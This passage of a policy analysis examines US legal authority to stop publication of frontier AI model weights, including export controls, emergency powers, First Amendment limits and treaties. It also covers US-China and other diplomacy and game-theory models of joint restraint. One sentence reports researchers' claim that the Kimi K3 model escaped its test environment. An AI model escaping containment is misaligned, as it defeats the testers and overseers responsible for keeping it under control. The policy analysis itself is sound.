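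## Whether the United States can bind its own developers

No federal law clearly lets the government stop an American company from publishing model weights. Officials could try several laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Anthropic's response in June 2026 showed that a company may obey a legally doubtful order within hours. But a foreign government that had made concessions in return for an American promise would worry that a company might refuse to obey, or that the next president might abandon the promise.

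### Export control law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology with military uses. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers model weights the clearest case for these controls because they are the technology itself. Commerce could therefore require a licence before an American company sent unpublished weights to a customer abroad.

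Publishing software takes it outside the regulations. The current text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, excludes unclassified software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, and posting it on a public internet site is one way to qualify. According to an official answer about scientific papers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the rules did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". That answer weighs against an argument Commerce might make, that the first upload is an export because the weights are private until it finishes. A company may therefore need permission to send its weights privately to a foreigner but not to publish them.

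Commerce wrote this exclusion and can narrow it, as it has for some encryption software and for files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. The firearms exception, added in 2020, is the closest precedent for weights because it covers files based on what they can do. Commerce could add a similar exception for the weights of models above a stated capability level.

Commerce can usually change export rules without first inviting comment, but the section on emerging technologies, which it cited in its June letter to Anthropic, requires a comment period. That section also requires officials to consider what other countries are developing and whether a control would limit the technology's spread. Both factors would count against a control on weights no better than those of China's best open model. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, concludes that many controls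 on AI software would be ineffective, but that courts tend to uphold the government's export decisions.

The same section directs the Secretary of State to propose any such control to the international groups that coordinate export controls. If a group has not adopted the control after three years, officials may decide whether the United States should continue it alone. A limit on weights agreed with other countries would suit this law better than a purely American one.

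### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block many dealings with foreigners. The Treasury has used the act to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act has an exception, the Berman Amendment of 1988, for "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception to block restrictions on TikTok.

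No court has settled whether model weights are informational materials. Weights are information in digital form, and people publish them for others to study, although they are not much like a film.

The Berman Amendment's exception for informational materials also limits some export controls, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as a limit that the export regulations lack. The emerging-technology section of U.S. Code's *Title 50* forbids Commerce to use that section on anything the amendment protects. If a company persuaded a court that weights are informational materials, the government could not restrict them under its emergency powers or one of the two provisions in the June letter, but Commerce could still use its more general export powers.

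### Hosted access as an export

In June, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company with immediate effect. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The other provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

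The letter relied on the theory that a company exports a model when a foreigner uses it. The main objection is that the user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model by distilling its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously recover source code from a compiled program, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs. Rozenshtein thinks individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. Blocking every answer would be justified only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the dispute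 was about whether they did.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The vote suggests that members doubted existing law covered such use. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion sued on June 23, claiming that the directive exceeded both export law and the emergency powers act. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

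Even if the theory is right, it gives Washington no control over weights that people run on their own machines. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

### The June 2 order's disclaimer

Trump's June 2 order on frontier models disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" (quoted in UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* interprets this clause as forbidding a licensing system and reports that the clause was already in the May draft.

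The clause means only that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing. It leaves other laws untouched, and Commerce relied on one of them in June. Still, an American negotiator who promised to restrain publication would have to explain why the president had disclaimed the most obvious means of doing so. A president can delete the clause with a new order, but that would not create the power to require licences. The consultancy EY expects mandatory preclearance to need an act of Congress, except as a condition of selling to the government.

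### Whether weights are speech

A new statute would solve the problem of authority, but it could still violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. How strictly courts review a law depends on what it restricts. A law that targets speech for its content must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few such laws survive. A law that targets what something does, and burdens speech only incidentally, must serve an important interest and be reasonably tailored to it. A law that restricts something other than speech needs little more than a rational purpose.

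Those who want strong First Amendment protection for AI models start from the content of language models. An essay in Lawfare argues that models built to produce expression are themselves a form of "pure speech", so restrictions on them should face the strictest test. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on Americans' right to receive information whatever its source, and on the editorial control developers exercise when they choose training data and set guardrails. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told NTIA that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models in particular.

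On the other side, Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines the legal risks of licensing, similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Salib argues that a model's answers aren't protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating through them. He would give models the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

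A reader's right to receive a model's answers doesn't obviously include a right to the model's weights, especially if a hosted version stays available, so the argument from answers gives a publisher of weights only limited support. The comparison with source code doesn't settle the question either. Even if nobody reads the numbers, researchers study published weights to learn how models work, so publishing them communicates something to experts.

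Courts therefore seem most likely to apply the intermediate test, and the result could depend on how Congress defines the limit. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers by itself looks like a safety rule, because it concerns something the model does. Limiting biological knowledge is closer to regulating content, even though the danger may be greater, because it concerns information the model might tell someone.

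### The encryption cases

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export strong encryption and treated posting the software online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code is expressive and that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking), because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and allowed no effective review by a court.

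The ruling never became settled precedent. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and in January 2000 the government loosened its rules. That April another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but indicated that the intermediate test applied because code also has a practical function. An appeals court in New York used similar reasoning in 2001 to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. These cases suggest that weights could be regulated even if they counted as speech. All of them concerned code that people had written for other people to read.

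In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Although a statute specifically restricted nuclear weapons information, the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. A Chinese release of comparable weights could end a lawsuit over American weights in the same way.

### What a licensing scheme would need

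Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. The Bernstein ruling and *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, indicate what those protections should be:

- a written standard that a company can test itself against
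- a short deadline, after which the company may publish unless a court has stopped it
- a duty on the government to go to court and prove the danger
- a quick decision by a judge, who could see secret evidence in private
- tests that ignore the model's political opinions

The June directive had almost none of these. The voluntary review scheme would also need changes before Congress could make it compulsory, because a company can't check its model against the NSA's classified threshold. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests borrowing from the way federal agencies certify aircraft and approve drugs in stages. But those systems put the burden of proof on the company, which is harder to defend if a court decides that weights are speech.

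These protections would also help abroad, because foreign governments could see the standard and the deadline, and would learn from a public ruling why Washington had allowed or stopped a release.

### Congress and the states

Congress has mostly worked on problems related to the open release of weights. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley came closest to restricting release itself. It would have banned exporting any model to China, including open ones, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. Because openly posted weights cannot be kept out of China, the ban would in effect have ended open release. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would only require developers to disclose information such as the sources of their training data (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). A bipartisan draft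 from June 2026 would set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

None of these bills would set a capability limit on publication. Any that this Congress doesn't pass before the next one begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

States have moved faster. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. California's law applies to both open and closed developers. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them if they don't follow it, so a company whose framework promised to withhold dangerous weights could be fined for releasing them. But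 the company can amend its framework, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they may well not cover a start-up that publishes weights.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It met strong opposition partly because it covered open models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State laws could support an American promise, but a state can't make that promise itself, and Congress could override state laws.

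### Treaties and executive agreements

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one. Many treaties also need a separate statute before courts will enforce them against companies. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the Senate approved it in April 1997, and Congress passed the law applying it to private companies in October 1998. At that pace, developers would go through many generations of closed models before the first binding rule on weights took effect. A treaty also cannot override the First Amendment.

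A president can make an executive agreement much faster than a treaty, with or without a vote in Congress. Without one, the president can promise only what existing law allows, and a successor can leave as easily as the president joined. Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, three years after Obama made it. He could do so without asking Congress because Obama had never submitted it as a treaty.

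The best combination is probably a statute that sets the domestic limit and an executive agreement that offers it to other governments. Congress could write the statute to take effect only after those governments accepted the same limit, so that American companies would not be restricted first. It could also keep companies bound until it changed the law, even if a president abandoned the agreement.

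### Promises across administrations

The United States has had a poor record of keeping AI rules in place since 2023. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months, his Diffusion Rule four months, and the controls on Anthropic's models 18 days. Policy can also change sharply within one administration. The Commerce Department dropped export controls on weights in May 2025, then used export law against two hosted models 13 months later.

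The Export Control Reform Act has lasted since 2018, through two changes of president, but it gives officials the discretion to apply it strictly one year and hardly at all the next. A law that only allowed the Commerce Department to restrict weights would have the same weakness. To reassure another government, Congress would have to require the restriction and limit the president's power to waive it.

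If an American rule has a 90% chance of surviving each year, it has about a 66% chance of surviving a four-year agreement. That is just below the two-thirds confidence a state needs if it would lose twice as much from a broken promise as it would gain from a kept one. None of the executive measures since 2023 has come close to a 90% chance of surviving each year. A statute might, since repealing it takes both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature.

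### One company announces a release

Suppose the US government has promised that no American company will publish weights above an agreed limit, but Congress has passed no new law. A company then announces that it will publish a model above the limit in two weeks.

| Who could act | Legal basis | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, by persuasion | None needed | Same day | The company can refuse, and threats could violate the First Amendment |
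| Commerce, by letter | Export control law | Hours | Publication takes weights outside the regulations |
| Commerce, by a new rule | Export control law | Days or weeks | First Amendment |
| President, by emergency order | Emergency powers act | Days | Exception for informational materials |
| Justice Department, by lawsuit | No statute clearly forbids the release | Days | Courts rarely stop publication in advance |
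| California's attorney general | SB 53 | Months | Fines, and only if the company breaks the state's rules |
| Congress | New statute | Months or years | First Amendment, though with the clearest authority |

Officials would probably start by asking developers to hold back their weights voluntarily. Asking worked in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went first to only about 20 organisations, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. A company that wants federal contracts might agree to wait, but one whose whole business depends on releasing open weights has more reason to refuse.

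Commerce could then send the company a letter, and the company's lawyers would have a good argument that it did not apply. But wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk ignoring the letter before a judge had ruled. The company would more likely sue at once. It would probably win, because Commerce's current regulations exclude software posted online.

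Commerce would do better to issue a new rule for weights above the limit, then send the letter under that rule. The dispute would then be mainly about the First Amendment. A judge might well order the company not to publish the weights during the case, since publication can't be undone. But a rule written in a few days against one company would look arbitrary, and it would look worse if the company had recently quarrelled with the administration. In 2026 a federal judge blocked the Federal Communications Commission from taking licensing action against the broadcaster ABC, finding a likely First Amendment violation, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *ABC v. FCC* (2026).

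Washington could therefore probably delay the release by weeks, with perhaps an even chance of stopping it for longer. It could do neither if the company posted the weights without announcing them first. Officials could punish the company only if a law already forbade the release, and by then other governments would have the model. Any statute backing the promise would need to require developers of the most capable models to notify the government before publishing, early enough for officials to test the model and go to court.

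## What other governments want and which American offers they could believe

Washington may be unable to guarantee that no American company will release its frontier weights. Another government might still accept an American promise to withhold them if it wanted the benefits offered with the promise and would lose little if the promise were broken. China matters most because its developers publish the strongest open models. India, France and the Gulf states have less influence over what becomes public, but they are likely customers for American models.

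### China's support for open weights

Almost all of China's models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, that Chinese developers chose openness to get their models built into the technology people use at home and abroad. The government has encouraged them. In its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to support open-source communities.

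Beijing may not support openness at every level of capability. If it imposed the export controls mentioned in the reports Uren cited, American offers would become more valuable. The controls would also show that the Chinese government can stop its developers from publishing, and Washington has not yet shown that it can stop its own. But Beijing could drop a rule it adopted alone as easily as the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule.

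In public, Xi Jinping has talked about control more than openness. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he urged AI safeguards at the White House in September. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November he called on the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. Neither article reports him mentioning open weights.

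Chinese experts have been more specific. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that several of them published in May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. She also warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and other things as security matters. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow work, such as joint exercises and exchanges on safety evaluation.

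These experts don't speak for the Chinese government, but any Chinese official would find it hard to give up Cai's first condition. It rules out a deal in which China restricts its open models while American ones stay exempt.

### What the three summits agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The table lists what came out of each meeting on AI.

| Meeting | Agreed on AI | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|
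| Beijing, May | Government talks on AI | Agenda and participants |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and what to do after a report |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side would check |

There is no public sign that the leaders discussed open weights at any of the three.

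The May agreement ended a two-year gap in AI talks between the United States and China, whose officials had last met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander describe that meeting as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into trade disputes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new talks were aimed at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, and Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that he expected a protocol of best practices for this. The Chinese announcement did not describe the scope of the talks.

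By September that purpose had disappeared from the published text. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council used nearly the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that about a week later Trump rejected those calls and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

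Bessent raised expectations again on November 10, telling an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list this item. In an interview after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent singled out the agreement on military decisions as the achievement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this may be the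 same military agreement described more broadly.

Taken literally, Bessent's aim in May would require limits on open weights, because non-state actors can download them like anyone else. But in September he told Congress that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He could hold both views if he wanted American companies to publish only models too weak to be dangerous, but the administration has not said which models those are. In November he called Chinese models "dangerous", said attackers were using them, and concluded that American companies must keep their lead, but he did not propose that either country publish less.

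### Whether to raise open weights at all

MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington to keep export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure over open-source policy out of the talks. They expect Beijing to see any such pressure as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies on the pretext of safety. The pressure would also contradict Washington's encouragement of open models at home.

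MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to use the talks to compare how they test for and reduce a few shared risks, such as hacking and weapons, rather than to negotiate. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt a safeguard because it thought the safeguard worthwhile, whether or not the other followed. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which each country had its own reasons to want. They reject trading better chips for limits on China's open models. They would welcome joint research on making open models harder to misuse, which they call an unsolved technical problem.

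Others wanted more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, proposed agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought the two governments might define red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled hacking and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas premature and said red lines could come once the two sides trusted each other more.

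A month after this advice, MacCarthy, writing alone, argued that the exemption for open models wastes the leverage that access to the American market provides. The two positions can be reconciled, because a demand that China give up open weights would hit Chinese companies hardest, while a test for all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic, would give Beijing less reason to complain. By then MacCarthy also had a new Chinese example, as researchers had reported that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

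Conditional market access is a trade, so it is somewhat at odds with the July commentary's advice to keep trades out of the dialogue. That advice makes sense for a first round of talks between governments that barely trust each other. Whether parallel action could ever limit open releases depends on how much each country would gain by being the only one to publish.

### A release game for two states

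Suppose the United States and China each have a company ready to publish the weights of a model above some level of danger, and each government decides whether to allow the release.

In this hypothetical scoring, each country gets 10 points if both withhold their weights. A country that publishes alone gains 4 points in users and influence, and the other loses 3. If both publish, they split the users, and each gains only 1. If one or both publish, criminals everywhere can use the weights, and each country loses 6 points from the resulting harm. The American score comes first in each pair.

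| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US withholds** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| **US publishes** | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |

If each country expects the other to withhold, neither wants to publish, because publishing alone would lower its score from 10 to 8. Withholding then needs no enforcement. But if the United States expects China to publish, it does better by publishing too, because it scores 5 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

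Let *p* be the chance that the other country withholds. Withholding is worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and publishing is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), so withholding is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. An American exemption for open models makes it hard for anyone in Beijing to be that confident that the United States will withhold.

Now suppose the harm is only 2, and nothing else changes.

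| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US withholds** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **US publishes** | 12, 5 | 9, 9 |

The two countries are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by publishing, whatever the other does, so both publish and get 9 when they could have had 10 by withholding. Even a government that fully trusted the other to withhold would publish, so they won't both withhold unless withholding is rewarded or publishing is penalized.

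The two games differ in whether the harm to the publishing country itself is greater than its gain from publishing alone, which is 4 in this example. If the harm were below 1, both countries would be better off publishing and would need no agreement.

How much a country harms itself by publishing weights depends on how they are misused. A virus made with a published model could spread back to the country that published it, so the first table is more likely to fit expert help with biological weapons. Whether it fits hacking is less clear, because a country's defenders can use the same weights to repair its software. Nobody has measured the harm in either case, so the two governments could disagree about which game they are playing.

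The gain from publishing alone also differs between the countries. The leading American companies make their money from closed models, while many Chinese ones rely on open weights to win users. Suppose the harm is 6 for both, but China would gain 7 by publishing alone. China would then get 11 by publishing while the United States withheld, and only 10 by withholding too, so even a fully believable American promise would not be enough to persuade China to withhold. Adding a reward worth more than 1 would be enough, if the reward stopped when China published. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this kind of trade.

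Other publishers can change the result too. Suppose a French company would release a comparable model three months later, and the harm of 6 builds up evenly over a year. By withholding their own models, the United States and China would avoid only a quarter of that harm, or 1.5. If users switch freely to the French model, the gain from publishing first also shrinks by three-quarters, from 4 to 1, and withholding is still better. If users stay with the first good model, the gain remains close to 4 and publishing is better.

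Repetition makes the second game easier to solve, because publishing is visible at once and the other country can respond with its next model. If both countries in the prisoner's dilemma publish in every round after a breach, the country that broke the agreement scores 12 in the round of the breach and 9 in each later round, while restraint would have scored 10 in every round. The totals are equal at 30 after three rounds, and restraint is ahead from the fourth. If a round is one generation of models, a few months long, the agreement has to look likely to last for more than about a year, and few American AI rules since 2023 have lasted that long.

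### India, France and the United Arab Emirates

India's government distrusts foreign chatbots more than foreign weights. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, because government data might leak. The same week, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers. In February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit that countries should develop open-source systems to increase trust and transparency. India also chose a local start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a national model.

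An American offer that required India to give up that effort would therefore face resistance. India might accept a limit on very dangerous releases more easily, because it would still have free models for ordinary work. But Indian officials would want a say in where the limit was set. Cai made a similar point about developing countries in general when she argued that AI governance must not become a closed club.

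France has its own open-weight developer, Mistral, and President Emmanuel Macron has urged people to use its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, preferring codes of conduct. At the Paris summit, which Macron and Modi co-chaired, France, India and China signed a statement calling for open and inclusive AI and warning against market concentration. The United States and Britain did not sign.

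France's position resembles the one it took in the nuclear talks of the 1970s, when it refused to give up its own technology but agreed to stop exporting part of it. It might similarly agree that Mistral should withhold a model that could help someone make a virus. It would have much less reason to accept a limit that stopped Mistral from publishing any model better than the best Chinese one, since Mistral competes with American companies that sell closed models worldwide.

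The United Arab Emirates has already accepted a version of the access bargain. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family, agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it with both governments' support. In May 2025 the Emirates agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, and the two governments announced a very large data-centre campus for American chips. A research institute funded by Abu Dhabi's government had been publishing the weights of its Falcon models since 2023, and the bargain did not require it to stop.

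The Emirati case suggests that a government will accept real limits on whose equipment it uses in return for computing power. It is weaker evidence that a government would stop publishing models in return for access to American ones. All three governments want AI they can keep running if a foreign supplier withdraws, and Washington's June directive gave them a new reason to want it.

### Four offers compared

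The United States could make four kinds of offer. The table shows how well each meets the four tests of a believable offer, given American policy in early December 2026.

| Offer | Does American conduct match? | Can American law bind? | Can others check? | Is it worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, in return for not developing or releasing rivals | Poorly, after the June cut-off | Weakly, since officials can restrict exports again | Access yes, secret development no | To some allies, but not to China |
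| A mutual limit on open releases | No, because of the August exemption | Not without a new statute | Yes, as soon as anyone publishes | Yes, if the danger is severe |
| A common pre-release test | Partly, since only closed models face review | Sharing methods needs no new law, but compulsory testing does | Partly, by retesting published weights | Modestly, at little cost |
| Market access for models that pass a test | Not yet, since there is no such test | More easily than a limit on publication | Mostly | Only if failing models lose access |

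Washington could hardly offer China access to closed American models in return for not building rivals. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos with organisations that needed to secure their software, grew to 150 members in 15 countries but had no Chinese members. Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

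China would also have little reason to accept, since it would give up the world's best open models for a lead of a few months. Adding chips to the offer might not help much. The Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, including on those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders even for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. That makes China unlikely to depend on American models, which it could only rent.

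For other countries, the decision depends on what they give up. Suppose state B gains 3 from American access but would lose 15 if Washington cut it off after B had closed its national AI programme. By the rule that trust must exceed *d* / (*b* + *d*), B needs to be more than 83% sure that Washington will maintain access. If B promised only not to publish its best weights, it would keep its engineers and models and might lose just 3 from a cut-off. It would then need to be just over 50% sure. Washington would do better to ask for the smaller promise, and the Emirati case suggests that it should offer computing power in return.

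**A mutual limit on open releases** is the easiest offer to check and the one that American policy contradicts most directly. It could cover only the most dangerous models, as most supporters of a capability limit want. But the United States would have to impose it on its own companies by law before other governments could plausibly have two-thirds confidence in it.

Withholding weights would also hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because many foreign customers would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Beijing might therefore want something extra in return for agreeing. It might also value the agreement itself if it came to fear misuse of open models at home.

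India, France and the United Arab Emirates would need to join the agreement eventually, because each has developers that could publish frontier weights. They would be easier to persuade if the limit on publishing were the same for every country and still allowed most open models.

A **common pre-release test** is the closest of the four to what the two governments have discussed. Bessent wanted to exchange testing methods, and both Cai and Xiao had asked for exchanges on model evaluation. EconoTimes quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

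A government gives up little by sharing a testing method, so it needs little trust to begin, and it learns what the other side considers dangerous. Agreeing on what is dangerous would also make the new incident channel more useful. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack common criteria for reporting an incident, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

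A common test won't restrain either government unless its results have consequences. Each might also use the test to find weaknesses in the other's models.

Washington could make this offer more believable without waiting for Congress by ending the exemption, inviting American developers of open models into the voluntary review, and publishing the standard used in the review. A foreign government would then see that American open models faced the same test it was being asked to adopt, although an American company could still decline to take part.

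**Market access for models that pass.** Under MacCarthy's proposal, a developer whose model passed the test could sell it in the United States, and American cloud companies and hosting sites could carry the weights. A developer whose model failed would lose those customers. Washington has more tools for restricting market access than for stopping an American company from publishing weights, and it has already told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

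However, Chinese developers already have most of this access, since American companies freely download and host their models. Offering them what they already have is worth nothing unless Washington would really take it away. MacCarthy's leverage therefore depends on a threat that the American technology industry helped to defeat in July. The threat might fare better if the rule also covered American models and affected only models that failed a published safety test, since most of the July objections were to restrictions on open models in general.

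Access to the American market may also be too small a reward. In the version of the game where China gains 7 by publishing alone, it needs a reward worth more than 1. If access to the American market were worth only half a unit, China would publish anyway. If India, the European Union and the Gulf states adopted the same test, and access to each of the four markets were worth half a unit, the total reward of 2 would be enough. Those governments might join because a model from Mistral or Sarvam that passed once could then enter every member's market.

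A wider group would also make Washington's promise easier to believe. If American officials relaxed the test for an American company, India or France could still refuse the model, and a Chinese developer that had passed would not lose every market because of one dispute with Washington. But the American government would have to let foreign testers keep an American model out of their markets, and Trump's opposition in Shenzhen to global rules suggests that this administration would not.

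China's terms would matter too, because a foreign model could pass a safety test and still fail the Chinese internet regulator's political review. An agreement could let each country keep its political rules for chatbots and recognise only safety-test results on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. It would then give neither China full access to foreign markets nor American companies full access to China's.

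Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Of the four offers, only an exchange of testing methods looks ready for that meeting, and Beijing would still need to confirm publicly that it wants such an exchange.
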